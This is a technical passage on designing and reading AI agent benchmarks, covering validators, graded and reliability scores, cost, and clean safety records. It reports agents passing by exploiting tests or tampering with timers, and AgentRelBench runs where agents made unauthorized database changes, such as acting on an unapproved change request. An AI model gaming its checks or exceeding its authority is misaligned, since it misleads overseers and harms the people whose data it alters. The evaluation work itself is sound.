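Models that write checks have trouble with false fails too. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested 36 combinations of models and settings, and in all of them the model-written validators were less reliable at accepting valid solutions than at rejecting invalid ones. In the records the researchers analyzed, most false fails came from validators that rejected every solution to their task. Some models had tested their validators only on solutions built to satisfy the validators' unjustified checks, and others had never confirmed that their validators could accept any solution. Model-written tests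 can also be too lenient. In *SWE-Mutation*, tests written by DeepSeek-V3.1 detected only 36% of planted errors.

Before adding a check to the suite, the builder can take these steps:

1. Find the sentence in the instruction or the policy that justifies it.
2. Confirm that it rejects the planted error or real run that prompted it.
3. Confirm that it accepts the reference solution and every known valid alternative.
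4. Regrade the archived runs and read a sample of those that newly fail.

If no sentence in the instruction justifies the check in step 1, the builder can add one, but must then rerun the agents because the old runs used a different instruction. For step 3, FrontierCode has each task's author write a valid solution that differs from the official one. The author also writes a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution and tries to get it past the grading.

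### Generating harder tasks

If the checks are sound and every model still passes them, the tasks need to be harder. A program can generate new tasks from a few settings that control how hard they are. The table shows three difficulty levels for the refund task.

| Setting | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late orders | 2 | 8 | 30 |
| Late orders with an earlier partial refund | 0 | 2 | 10 |
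| Late orders paid with two cards | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Orders that look late but arrived on time | 0 | 5 | 40 |

One validator can grade all three levels if it calculates the expected refunds from the starting data. For each late order, every card should receive the amount charged to it minus any earlier refund. The builder can then generate thousands of tasks without writing an answer key for each.

Higher difficulty settings don't guarantee harder tasks, so the builder has to run some models to confirm the levels. *Agentick* (2026) did this for 37 kinds of generated task, such as finding keys to open doors in a grid. Higher levels have larger grids, more obstacles and longer solutions. The table shows the average success of four agents, each tested on 25 generated versions per task and level.

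| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model fine-tuned on examples | 64.7% | 46.7% | 36.9% | 30.3% |
| Agent trained by trial and error | 60.6% | 27.7% | 16.0% | 10.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49.4% | 33.2% | 22.3% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 44.5% | 25.9% | 11.0% | 9.8% |

Every agent did worse at each higher level of difficulty. The agent trained by trial and error was second on easy tasks but fell behind GPT-5 mini on the others, so a ranking at one level may not hold at the next. These are small models, and the levels might not distinguish between stronger ones.

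Asking a model to "write a harder task" is less dependable. According to *AutoGym* (2026), tasks that a model writes in one pass often have complicated wording but are no harder to solve. AutoGym instead sets features separately, such as the number of steps and the number of distracting details.

A task can also seem hard because it is impossible. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) generates tasks from varied sequences of tool calls and tests each one by giving an agent the solution's tool calls out of order and with their details missing. If the agent can still reach the required final state, the task is solvable, though it may be much harder for an agent without this hint.

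A longer task can lower an agent's score even when no single step is harder. An agent that handles each order correctly 99% of the time will get all 30 orders right only 74% of the time. A lower score on level 3 might therefore come from the number of orders rather than the complicated payments. The builder can find out which by raising one setting at a time.

### Problems that are hard to solve but easy to check

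For some problems, checking an answer takes much less work than finding one. Suppose the shop's agent has to fit 60 parcels into five vans without exceeding any van's weight limit. Finding an arrangement may take a long search, but a validator only has to add up the weight in each van and confirm that every parcel appears once. It can accept any valid arrangement, including ones its author never thought of.

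A proof checker can likewise test every step of a formal proof mechanically, however long the proof took to find. *SeVerus* (2026) uses proofs about Rust programs. Each of its 60 sampled tasks, called quests, has a series of levels. The agent receives many of the supporting results (lemmas) at the lower levels and has to prove more of them itself at higher levels.

GPT-6 Sol reached the top level on 52 of the 60 quests, but those quests contained only about a third of all the levels. It rebuilt the entire proof on three small projects. On a larger one, it proved 47 of 153 lemmas, and on the largest, which has 655 lemmas, it succeeded only when it was given nearly the whole proof. Counting completed quests would put the model near the maximum score, even though much of the work remains unsolved.

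A quick check can still mislead if the requirement or answer key it relies on is wrong. A proof can be valid even when the requirement it proves is badly written, and FrontierMath's answer key contained errors even though its grading was automatic.

### Linking a new version to the old one

A model that scores 66% on a harder suite after scoring 96% on the old one hasn't necessarily become worse. Developers change tests so often that a new model's scores frequently can't be compared with the previous model's. Dong and colleagues examined the reports that seven companies published with 57 of their main models, and found that only about a third of the agent results were comparable with those for the same company's previous model.

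The builder can link two versions by running some of the same models, called anchors, on both. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) calls this common-person linking, a term from school testing. The method suits language models because every model can take every test, which is rarely practical for people.

This invented example runs three anchors on the old and new refund suites. The last column uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of pass rate to failure rate. In the simplest item response model, the log-odds equal ability minus difficulty.

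| Anchor | Old suite | New suite | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 98% | 80% | 2.5 |
| Q | 96% | 66% | 2.5 |
| R | 90% | 42% | 2.5 |

The drops are similar, so the new suite is about 2.5 log-odds units harder. A new model that scores 88% on it has log-odds of 2.0. Adding 2.5 gives 4.5, or 98.9% on the old suite. The builder can report both figures without running the new model on the old tasks.

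Real anchors will not agree this closely. A model at the old suite's ceiling makes a poor anchor because the estimate of its ability is so uncertain, and a perfect score has no finite log-odds. Older, weaker models are therefore useful as anchors, even though they don't help to rank current ones. Models with downloadable weights are safest, since a company can withdraw a hosted model before the suite's next version is ready.

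The number of anchors needed depends on how precise the link must be. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) estimates that detecting a 10% departure in the relation between two versions would take about 23 to 31 models scored on both, under strong assumptions about noise. It had only six models with scores on both MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. MMLU-Pro also has different answer options and requires more reasoning, so the two tests may not measure the same ability.

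Dong and colleagues needed fewer anchors. They split ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests, into an older half and a harder, newer half. They linked the halves by rerunning three anchors, and the accuracy was within 1 to 3 points of what they got by rerunning every old model. They used graded contest scores, which contain more information per task than pass-or-fail results, so three anchors may not be enough for a suite like the shop's.

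### Which benchmarks keep separating models

The study of 60 benchmarks by Akhtar and colleagues also examined which design choices go with slower saturation. Several popular safeguards made no clear difference. Benchmarks with private test questions were about as saturated as public ones, although the sample had only four private benchmarks. Benchmarks with open-ended questions were no less saturated than multiple-choice ones, and the same was true of varied questions compared with templated ones.

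Differences in age make other comparisons hard to interpret. Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were 16 months younger on average, so developers had had less time to improve their models' scores. Benchmarks with documented faults were more saturated, but they were almost 21 months older. The faults may have contributed to saturation, or people may have had longer to find them.

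Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age. This somewhat supports expert authorship, but the study was observational and the groups still differed in age. Fully synthetic benchmarks also had low saturation, but most were too new for a fair comparison.

Larger test sets had lower saturation, even after the researchers accounted for benchmark age and other features. Part of this relationship comes from the formula, because the saturation index falls as the number of tasks grows, even if the gap between the models stays the same. More tasks make a comparison more precise, but the study can't show that models also take longer to reach the ceiling on large benchmarks.

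Akhtar and colleagues recommend updating benchmarks regularly and deciding in advance when to revise or retire them. The shop could adopt a rule such as "move to the next level when the best three models fall into one tier above 90%". Setting this rule before seeing any results prevents a company from changing the test only when a competitor takes the lead.

### How long harder tasks last

Even very difficult tasks may not stay difficult for long. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, its hardest set of mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as the technology news site QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The scores are not strictly comparable because the first used the original 50 problems and the second used the corrected set of 43. Part of the rise may therefore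 come from better answer keys.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions, lost most of its room for higher scores even faster. In tests by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, the best model scored 0.5% at the launch in March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on September 3 with the foundation's standard scaffold. With another scaffold that used OpenAI's features for managing long inputs, the same model scored 99.9% that day. How much room is left depends on which scaffold the builder considers fair.

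Developers had strong reasons to work on these two well-known benchmarks, so a private suite for a narrow job might last longer. But its builder should still expect to need another version, and should consider how much work that will take before writing the first. The maintainers who wrote FrontierCode spent more than 40 hours on each task, or over 6,000 hours for all 150. A generator with a difficulty setting takes much less work to renew, though it covers only the kinds of difficulty its author included. Raising the pass mark on existing tasks takes even less work, but Dong and colleagues found that this only moves the problem to a different range of ability.

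## Scoring quality, reliability and cost beyond pass or fail

A validator often measures more than it reports. Suppose an agent has to speed up the shop's order search, which takes 100 seconds, and the validator passes any correct version that takes 25 seconds or less. A version that takes 24 seconds and one that takes 2 seconds both pass. The validator has to time each version anyway, so it could report the times along with the pass.

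A 10-second limit would separate these two agents, but it would stop being useful once most agents finish in under 10 seconds. The builder can instead score the time itself, measure consistency by running each task several times, and measure cost from the bill for each run, all without a judge model.

### A gate and a measured quantity

In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong and colleagues split the score into a gate and an objective. The gate is an ordinary pass-or-fail validator. For the order search, it checks that the new version returns the same orders as the old one and that the agent has not tampered with the timer. A run that fails the gate scores 0, however fast the search is.

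The objective applies only to runs that pass the gate. It places the measured quantity on a scale where a baseline, such as the original program, scores 0 and a strong reference, such as an expert's version, scores 1:

```
x     = log(measured / baseline) / log(reference / baseline)
score = x, but never below 0 or above 3
```

With a baseline of 100 seconds and a reference of 25, the scores are:

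| Search time | x | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 200 seconds | -0.5 | 0 |
| 50 seconds | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 25 seconds | 1 | 1 |
| 10 seconds | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| 1 second | 3.32 | 3 |

The logarithm gives equal credit for equal ratios. Halving the time adds 0.5 here, whether the search goes from 100 seconds to 50 or from 20 to 10. Dong and colleagues derive this form by requiring that the score not depend on the unit and that two successive improvements earn as much as a single improvement of the same total size. The logarithm is the only continuous function that meets both requirements.

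A linear scale would give 1.2 for 10 seconds and 1.32 for 1 second, so a tenfold speedup would add only 0.12. Where higher numbers are better, a linear scale instead lets a few huge values dominate the average. When Dong and colleagues tried it on ALE-Bench, the set of 40 programming contests, 5% of the tasks supplied 79% of the total score, compared with 11% for the same tasks on a logarithmic scale. A linear scale is better for quantities with no natural zero, such as many of the metrics in Kaggle's data-science contests, because their ratios mean little.

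The cap of 3 keeps one task from dominating the total score. If the reference is barely better than the baseline, the formula divides by a number close to zero, and small improvements earn very large scores. In SWE-fficiency, a benchmark for making software faster, the expert sped up one program by a factor of only 1.001. Without the cap, that task would account for a third of the total score. The number 3 is a convention, and only 4% of runs on ALE-Bench reached it. If runs often hit the cap, the reference is weak and the builder should find a better one.

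Times also vary between measurements, so a validator that times the same program twice may return two different scores. The builder can keep the score deterministic by timing each version several times, saving the measurements with the run, and calculating the score from them. Times depend on the computer too, so Dong and colleagues measure the baseline and the reference on the machine that ran the agent's version, and use only ratios in the score.

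### Rescoring the ALE-Bench runs

ALE-Bench suits a test of this method because its contests have no perfect answer and better programs earn higher scores. Dong and colleagues rescored released runs from 145 models in several ways and counted the tiers among the top ten.

| Score for the same runs | Tiers in the top ten |
|---|---|
| Official contest score | 3 |
| Pass or fail against the median human contestant | 1 |
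| Partial credit up to the median human, none beyond | 1 |
| Graded score with room above the median human | 3 |

Under pass-or-fail scoring, five models passed 39 of the 40 contests. Nearly half of all runs beat the median human, but this scoring ignored by how much. The graded score's third tier is uncertain because there were only 40 tasks. When Dong and colleagues resampled the tasks, the graded score separated the models into at least two tiers 99.6% of the time, while pass-or-fail scoring put them all in one tier every time.

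They also tried a higher bar on the same tasks, dividing the models into 46 released by the end of 2025 and 95 released later. Requiring a program to match the contest winner split the top ten newer models into two tiers, but 89% of the older models and 73% of the newer ones then scored zero on every task. A bar tuned to separate the older models put the top ten newer models back in a single tier. Each bar distinguished models only within a narrow range of ability.

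Using several thresholds at once worked much better. With six per task, the newer top ten again formed three tiers. A builder whose checks can only return pass or fail could therefore set six time limits on the order search and capture much of what the exact time shows.

The release dates of 63 newer models are reconstructions, but the result also held for the 32 with dates that Dong and colleagues could verify. A larger limitation is that ALE-Bench already distinguished between its models before its results were converted to pass or fail. The experiment therefore shows how a pass mark can create a ceiling, but not how many existing pass-or-fail benchmarks hide useful differences above their pass marks.

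### Differences among passing runs on Terminal-Bench

Some tests in Terminal-Bench 2.0 measure a quantity and then discard it. For example, one test times a database query that the agent had to speed up.

Dong and colleagues reran 13 such tasks after adding one or two lines to each test to print the quantity. Four models attempted each task three times, and the 156 runs cost about $115. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on pass rate, which distinguished only GPT-5.3-Codex from the others.

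The tied models differed greatly on individual tasks. All their runs passed a task that involved optimizing an investment portfolio program, but Claude Opus 5 had a median speedup of 10.9 times, while the other two had 1.3 times, about the same as the reference solution. On another task, which was to recover a neural network, the median error ranged from 0.016 to 0.60. Across the whole experiment, 69% of passing runs beat the reference.

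These differences did little to rank the models overall. Pass or fail results separated three of the six pairs of models. Adding the printed quantities separated a fourth pair, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when only passing runs were compared. Three runs per task are too few for a firm ranking, so the rerun is better evidence that pass marks hide large differences than that one of these models is better.

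Cheating was also visible in the printed numbers. Two of GPT-5.3-Codex's runs had passed by exploiting the test, and both had unusual values. A graded score makes cheating more serious because an agent that exploits the timer could earn a 3 instead of an ordinary pass. The gate therefore has to be at least as strict as the validator it replaces.

### Where a graded score adds little

Many tasks have no suitable quantity. Only 18 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks have one, and Dong and colleagues found none in small samples from SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld-Verified and τ²-bench. The shop's refund task has none either, because a $40 refund is either right or wrong. The builder could count tool calls, but rewarding fewer calls might discourage an agent from checking the order first.

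A graded score also requires runs that beat the reference. Only 3.7% of runs on METR's tasks did, and METR capped the scores at the reference before releasing them, so Dong and colleagues could not calculate the full graded score.

Graded scores can separate models less clearly than pass or fail does. MLE-bench, a set of Kaggle machine-learning contests, officially counts medals. Its top ten form four tiers by medal count but only three by graded score, because a few extreme values add noise to the average. The tiers also depend on how a benchmark combines its task scores. SWE-fficiency's official score is a harmonic mean, in which failed tasks dominate, and it puts all seven models in one tier. Counting the programs on which a model matched the expert gives four tiers.

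### Passing the same task every time

The refund suite needs a different extension of the scale, because its agents can't beat the reference but may not match it in every run. The measure pass^k is the probability that an agent passes the same task in all of k independent runs. Bjarnason and colleagues, who credit it to τ-bench, note that many papers report only the single-attempt pass rate, and too often estimate it from one run per task.

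If an agent has the same chance of passing on every run, pass^k is that chance multiplied by itself k times:

```
0.99^8 = 0.92
0.95^8 = 0.66
```

Two agents that are 4 points apart on one run are therefore 26 points apart when they must pass all eight. As with combined checks, the extra evidence comes from the additional results, not from multiplying them. On 50 equally difficult tasks, the 4-point gap is about 3.3 times its standard error with eight runs per task, but only 1.2 times with one.

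A related measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. It suits work where someone can try several solutions and keep one that works, such as fixing a bug when there are good tests. For refunds, pass^k is more relevant because every attempt moves real money.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* gives both kinds of figure for its 507 business tasks, each of which every model attempted 20 times.

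| Model | Passes one run | Passes all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

If Claude Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance of passing every task on each run, it would pass all 20 runs on about 0.03% of tasks. It passed all 20 on nearly half, so its failures must be concentrated in particular tasks. Kimi-K3's failures are more scattered, so it trails Claude Opus 5 by 9 points in average pass rate but by 30 in the share of tasks passed on every run. Qwen3.8-27B passed 89.4% of the tasks at least once but very few of them every time. An agent that always fails at disputed refunds may need a new tool or clearer instructions, while one that fails occasionally might benefit from a final check of its own work.

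A model played the customer and phrased its replies differently each time, so the 20 runs were not exact repetitions. This makes the figures more realistic for a support agent, but some of the inconsistency may come from the simulated customer.

Estimating pass^k for a single task takes more runs than one might expect. The usual estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs, drawn from those recorded, that contain only passes. *AgentWorld* (2026), a system for testing agents with simulated users, gives the example of an agent with eight passes in ten runs. Only one of the 45 possible groups of eight runs leaves out both failures, so the estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%.

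*AgentWorld* interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. An agent that passes 80% of the time has a 17% chance of passing eight in a row. The formula is correct on average but very noisy for one task. In ten runs, such an agent passes all ten about 11% of the time, which gives an estimate of 100%, and exactly nine about 27% of the time, which gives an estimate of 20%. The builder can reduce the noise by averaging the estimates over many tasks or making many more than k runs. As with a perfect score on a whole suite, the estimated standard error is zero when every run of a task passes. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) makes this point about pass@k.

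Runs may also share conditions that affect them all. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) mentions a shared prompt template and the state of a cache. If the builder makes all eight runs while the shop's tracking service is working, they may all pass, but during an outage they may all fail. The paper recommends checking whether passes and failures cluster more than they would if the runs were independent. Spreading the runs over several days makes clustering easier to see and gives rare violations more chances to appear.

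Graded quality scores can also measure reliability if the builder sets a pass mark. *Claw-Eval* (2026) counts a task as reliably passed when all k runs score at least 0.75. Moving the mark to 0.70 or 0.80 left the ranking over three runs much the same, with rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.93. Moving it to 0.90 lowered the correlation to 0.74, so a reliability ranking should state the pass mark used.

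A pass^k of zero can mean that an agent cannot do the tasks or that it does them inconsistently, and reporting pass@k beside it helps tell these apart. On one group of 18 tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of analytical work in several stages, 11 of 13 agents never passed the same task three times. One of these 11 also had a pass@3 of zero, so it lacked the ability to do the tasks. The rewards for its attempts at the same task still differed by 0.20 on average, which neither measure shows.

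### Credit for unfinished work

Partial credit gives points within a single run for the parts an agent completed. In the refund task, an agent that refunds both orders but messages only one customer has made three of the four required changes, so it would score 75%.

Partial credit measures something different from pass^k. The table shows invented results for three agents on 100 tasks that each require four changes. All three agents average 90% partial credit.

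| Agent | Pattern of failures | Partial credit | Pass rate | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | Does nothing on the same 10 tasks every time | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| O | Does nothing in a random 10% of runs | 90% | 90% | 43% |
| P | Leaves out one change in a random 40% of runs | 90% | 60% | 2% |

Partial credit measures progress, the pass rate measures finished work, and pass^k measures whether an agent finishes the work every time. A shop would prefer agent N because the shop could send the ten difficult kinds of task to a person. A developer might be most interested in agent P, which nearly succeeds in every run and may be leaving out the same message each time.

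Partial credit separates agents only where some of them fail. It can separate agents tied at a low score, such as those in the shop's incident suite, by showing which come closest to passing. It doesn't help when every run passes, because passing runs already have full credit. When the benchmarks were rescored, credit up to the median human left the top ten tied on ALE-Bench, while credit for partly matching the expert raised the number of tiers on SWE-fficiency from four to five.

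The builder should give credit for changes to the final state, not for following the reference solution's steps. Changes that belong together should earn credit only if the agent makes all of them, because partial work can be worse than none. For example, if a customer asks for an exchange and the agent cancels the old order without creating the new one, the customer ends up with nothing. A forbidden change should still bring the score to zero. Otherwise, an agent that cancels a stranger's order could offset that error by sending its messages properly.

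Failures also differ in how much harm they do. Kapoor and colleagues note that web benchmarks give the same score of zero to an agent that declines to answer and one that leaks a user's credit card number. Partial credit could make this worse by scoring the second agent higher because it completed more of the task. Evaluators should report harmful failures separately.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* gives no partial credit in its scores, though its sandbox can return each check as a separate reward for training. The researchers removed training tasks that Qwen3.8-27B seemed likely to pass almost always or almost never, then trained it on the overall verdict alone. Its pass rate still rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. When a model never completes a task, the overall verdict gives it nothing to learn from, so rewards for separate checks would be more useful.

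### Cost as a separate axis

Agents with the same pass rate can differ widely in cost. Dong and colleagues found token counts for six of the tied top ten agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and median token use per run varied among them by a factor of 7.3. For the four agents with known prices, the median cost per run ranged from $0.44 to $2.47. The cheapest of these used the model with the highest price per token, so price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a task.

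Here are three invented agents for the refund suite:

| Agent | Pass rate | Cost per run | Cost per successful run |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 98% | $0.50 | $0.51 |
| S | 99% | $2.50 | $2.53 |
| T | 97% | $0.90 | $0.93 |

Agent R is both cheaper and more successful than agent T, so there is no reason to choose T. Agents R and S are on the Pareto frontier, the set of agents that no other agent beats on one measure without being worse on the other. The choice between them depends on how much a failure costs. Agent S costs $2 more per run and prevents one failure in 100 runs, which comes to $200 per failure prevented. A shop should choose R if it can correct a failed refund with a $10 phone call, and S if it expects each failure to cost $500.

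The builder of a public benchmark doesn't know how much each reader values quality relative to cost, so a single score combining the two would apply one exchange rate to everyone. Such a score may also mostly measure cost. Dong and colleagues tried one on ALE-Bench, and among the newer models its correlation with the human contest rating was -0.35. When they changed the exchange rate between quality and cost from 0.5 to 2, 129 of 137 neighboring pairs switched places. They recommend reporting quality first, with cost beside it, and stating the range of exchange rates over which any claimed lead holds.

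Kapoor and colleagues plotted accuracy against cost on nine benchmarks with models from 2025. On average, less than a third of the models were on the frontier, and the most expensive model was on it for only one benchmark. The scaffold also mattered. On Online Mind2Web, a web browsing test, one combination of model and scaffold cost $171 and another cost $1,577, but their accuracy differed by only two points.

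Their results also show why the builder should save token counts as well as dollars. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for three of eight benchmarks when they counted tokens, but for only one when they counted dollars. Prices also change quickly. OpenAI's o3, for example, became 80% cheaper after its release. Anyone with the token counts and a dated price list can recalculate the bill. Running time is harder to compare, because Kapoor and colleagues ran many agents in parallel and limits on the providers' servers could slow some down.

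Dong and colleagues compared models with the same scaffold on SWE-bench Verified. Cost per accepted run separated the models in four of the eight neighboring pairs with tied pass rates. They attribute most of this separation to token prices and to how much each model writes, so lower cost is not evidence of greater ability.

### What judges find in passing traces

A suite that every model passes also has full traces of every correct run, and these may show stronger models solving easy tasks in recognizably different ways. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested this by using past results in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity to simulate saturation.

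The researchers took the models from one half-year as references and called a task saturated if the three best references had all solved it. They then gave several methods only correct traces from these tasks and asked them to predict how able 16 newer models were. The true values came from the remaining, harder tasks, which the methods never saw. Lower errors are better:

| Method | Mean squared error |
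|---|---|
| Baseline that gives every new model the references' average ability | 1.37 |
| Embeddings, which turn each trace into a list of numbers | 1.01 |
| Judge that rates one trace from 1 to 10 | 1.01 |
| Fixed features of the trace | 0.86 |
| Judge that compares two traces and picks the abler model | 0.26 |

Comparing pairs of traces cut the error by a factor of 5.3. The fixed features, such as length, number of tool calls and frequency of words that express doubt, are the closest method to a rule-based validator. Their average error was lower than the baseline's, but the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.40 on a test that also penalizes unstable predictions). In coding alone, the improvement was significant on that test, with the error falling from 2.14 to 0.70. But a second analysis found no clear gain in any of the four fields, so the coding result is only tentative.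 The features also became much less accurate when reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought, first appeared in early 2025. In mathematics, their error for that half-year was 578, compared with 3.4 for the baseline.

The judge's advantage is real but smaller than 5.3 suggests. The baseline is easy to beat because it assumes that new models are no better than the last half-year's. The definition of saturation was also loose enough to include tasks that some of the models had failed. When the researchers kept only tasks that every model in the period had solved, as in a suite at its ceiling, the judge roughly halved the error. In coding it still cut the error by a factor of about five, but in science it did slightly worse than the baseline.

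Judges can also prefer a trace for poor reasons. On one physics question, two models gave the same correct answer, and the judge chose the one with the longer derivation but missed a mistake in it about the sum of two squares. Judges from late 2024 also badly underestimated the first reasoning models in mathematics. Removing the reasoning from the traces only halved that error, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

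The gain depends on a judge, so an outsider can't recompute the score or trace it to a named check. Developers who knew about the scoring might train their models to write impressive derivations. The judging cost $55 to $105 for each half-year's models, while the fixed features were free. The method also needs reference models whose ability on harder tasks is already known, so it can delay the need for a harder suite but can't replace one.

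The gain justifies using a judge to look for differences, at least in coding and cybersecurity, but not to set the official score. If a judge keeps preferring model A's refund traces to model E's, the builder can read the pairs and find out why. Perhaps model A confirms the delivery date with the carrier before it refunds a late order, while model E relies on the customer's claim. The builder can add that check to the shop's policy, write a trace rule for it and run both models again. If the only difference is that model A writes longer explanations to itself, the two models remain tied.

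## Reading a safety check that finds no violations

A safety check passes when nothing forbidden happens, so an agent can pass it without doing anything right. Suppose a shop allows refunds only to the customer who paid. In 300 test runs, a caller asks for a refund on someone else's order, and the validator finds no violations.

When a check finds no violations, the agent may be safe, but there are other explanations. Violations may be too rare to appear in 300 runs. The caller's story may be so implausible that no agent would believe it, or the agent may have stopped before it could issue a refund. The rule may also miss the violation, for example by checking the name on the refund but not the card. The builder can test these explanations with an exact bound on the violation rate, repeated runs, a record that the agent reached the decision, and planted violations that the validator has to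 catch.

### How much a clean record rules out

The exact interval for a perfect score also works for a clean record. Only the upper limit on the violation rate matters here, so the whole 5% risk of error goes on that side. After n independent clean runs, the 95% bound is:

```
upper bound = 1 - 0.05^(1/n)
```

If a validator finds no violations in 300 runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate is 0.99%. The rule of three approximates this bound by dividing 3 by the number of runs, which gives 1%. At that rate, a shop with 10,000 such requests would pay about 100 strangers.

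Ruling out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence takes 299 clean trials, according to Kaur (2026) in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. The earlier figure of about 370 runs for a 99% pass rate is higher because it came from a two-sided interval. Weaker claims need fewer runs. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests agents trained by trial and error, needs about 45 clean episodes to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence. If one violation occurs, ruling out a 1% rate with 95% confidence takes 473 runs instead of 299.

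A clean record is much stronger evidence about common violations than about rare ones. Kaur considers a test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and asks whether a clean result shows that a developer has halved the rate of harm. If the rate was 1%, a clean result is about 14 times as likely after the improvement as before it. If the rate was 0.1%, it is only 1.3 times as likely, which is almost no evidence. If the rate was 1 in 100,000, a clean result on even 100,000 prompts would be only about 1.6 times as likely. Kaur concludes that evidence about very rare harms has to come from something other than larger sets of ordinary prompts.

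### When the deployed agent can keep trying

The bound applies to one run, but a deployed agent may get many attempts. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) show that the risk across those attempts depends on what the agent loses when one fails.

In their example, a dangerous task has four steps that the agent must complete in sequence. Evaluators start the agent at the beginning of each step ten times, and it fails all 40 attempts. At 97.5% confidence, its chance of success at every step could still be as high as 8.8%, because an agent with that success rate would fail all 40 attempts about 2.5% of the time (0.912^40 ≈ 0.025).

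If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row, which has a probability of 0.088^4, or about 6 in 100,000. Such a streak could begin at 166 places in 169 attempts, so the chance of completing the task is at most 1%. If the agent instead keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in total, and the chance exceeds 1% at the 11th attempt. The same 40 failures therefore support a 1% limit for 169 attempts if failures erase progress, but for only 10 if they don't.

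Both figures assume that the agent's chance of success at each step in deployment is never higher than in the test, whatever has happened before. The test doesn't check this assumption, and it may not hold for an agent that learns from its failures.

### Violations that appear only in some runs

Repeating a scenario matters because the same agent may break a rule in one run and follow it in the next. If it breaks the rule in 16% of runs, a single run has an 84% chance of showing no violation. The chance that k runs all show none is 0.84^k, which is 5.2% for 17 runs and 4.3% for 18. The builder therefore needs 18 runs for at least a 95% chance of seeing a violation.

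| Violation rate per run | Chance that one run misses it | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 5 |
| 16% | 84% | 18 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 99% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 2,995 |

The 16% comes from AgentRelBench, where Khurdi measured how consistently agents do damage. Nine models from six families worked on 20 tasks in a simulated company's customer service and IT departments, in 2,128 total runs. Damage meant any database change outside the task's allowed list. A wrong result within the agent's authority counted as a failed task but not damage.

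Khurdi developed the tasks with four models and fixed the analysis rules in advance. The confirmatory results come from three new models, with 8 runs on most tasks and 16 or 32 on the rest. Khurdi also ran two Claude models under the same protocol but had designated their results as exploratory. The table lists the models roughly from least to most capable. Its last column covers the task in which the agent should leave a change request alone because the review board has not approved it.

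| Model | Tasks with damage (of 20) | Runs with damage on the approval task |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 1 of 8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 2 | 1 of 8 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 3 | 4 of 16 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2 | 1 of 16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2 | 12 of 16 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1 | 12 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 4 of 32 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 1 of 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 5 of 32 |

No model did damage in every run of any task, and the highest rate was 12 of 16 runs. Across the 13 pairs of model and task in which the development models did damage, a single run missed it 80% of the time on average.

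The number of tasks with damage fell from 7 for the smallest model to 1 for the most capable, but the remaining damage was still hard to find. Claude Opus 4.6 did damage in 5 of 32 runs (16%) on the approval task. The 95% interval for that rate is 5.3% to 32.8%, so seeing the damage could take from 8 to about 55 runs.

Opus did no damage in 192 runs on the other 19 tasks. Treated as one sample, those runs put an upper bound of 1.5% on its average rate of damage across those tasks. The rate on a single task could still be much higher, because 14 of the tasks had only eight runs each, and eight clean runs are compatible with a rate as high as 31%.

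### What the AgentRelBench results leave uncertain

Khurdi set a minimum of eight model-task pairs with damage for estimating how often a single run misses damage, but the confirmatory models did damage in only five. The estimate from those five was 57.5%, which Khurdi reports as descriptive only. The original plan was also ambiguous about how to weight the pairs, and giving more weight to those with more damage lowers the estimate to 49.4%, just below the planned threshold of 50%.

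The 80% figure has its own weaknesses. It comes from the models used to develop the tasks, and the records of which software versions produced it are incomplete. Three combinations of model and task also had more errors than the plan allowed, and Khurdi kept their results instead of repeating the runs. In one of these combinations, which is among the five confirmatory pairs, nine of Mistral's 16 runs ended in an error after the agent had done damage. Removing that pair would raise the 57.5% to 62.5%.

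No task caused damage in every run, but this finding is more reliable for the tasks tested than for agent work in general. None of the five damaging pairs did damage every time, yet by the same upper-bound formula, up to 45% of such pairs could still do so. Khurdi also designed 16 of the 20 tasks to produce damage in some runs but not others. A sample of ordinary office work might include more tasks that cause damage in every run, or fewer that cause any damage.

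The trend with capability is uncertain because the models also differ in family and training, and the middle of the range is nearly flat. But more capable models had more runs in which they could do damage, which makes the low counts for the most capable ones more convincing. Counting damaging runs also ignores how much damage each one did. In one run, Mistral reassigned 189 customer cases that it should have left alone, and that run counts the same as one with a single unauthorized note.

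### Scenarios that give no reason to break the rule

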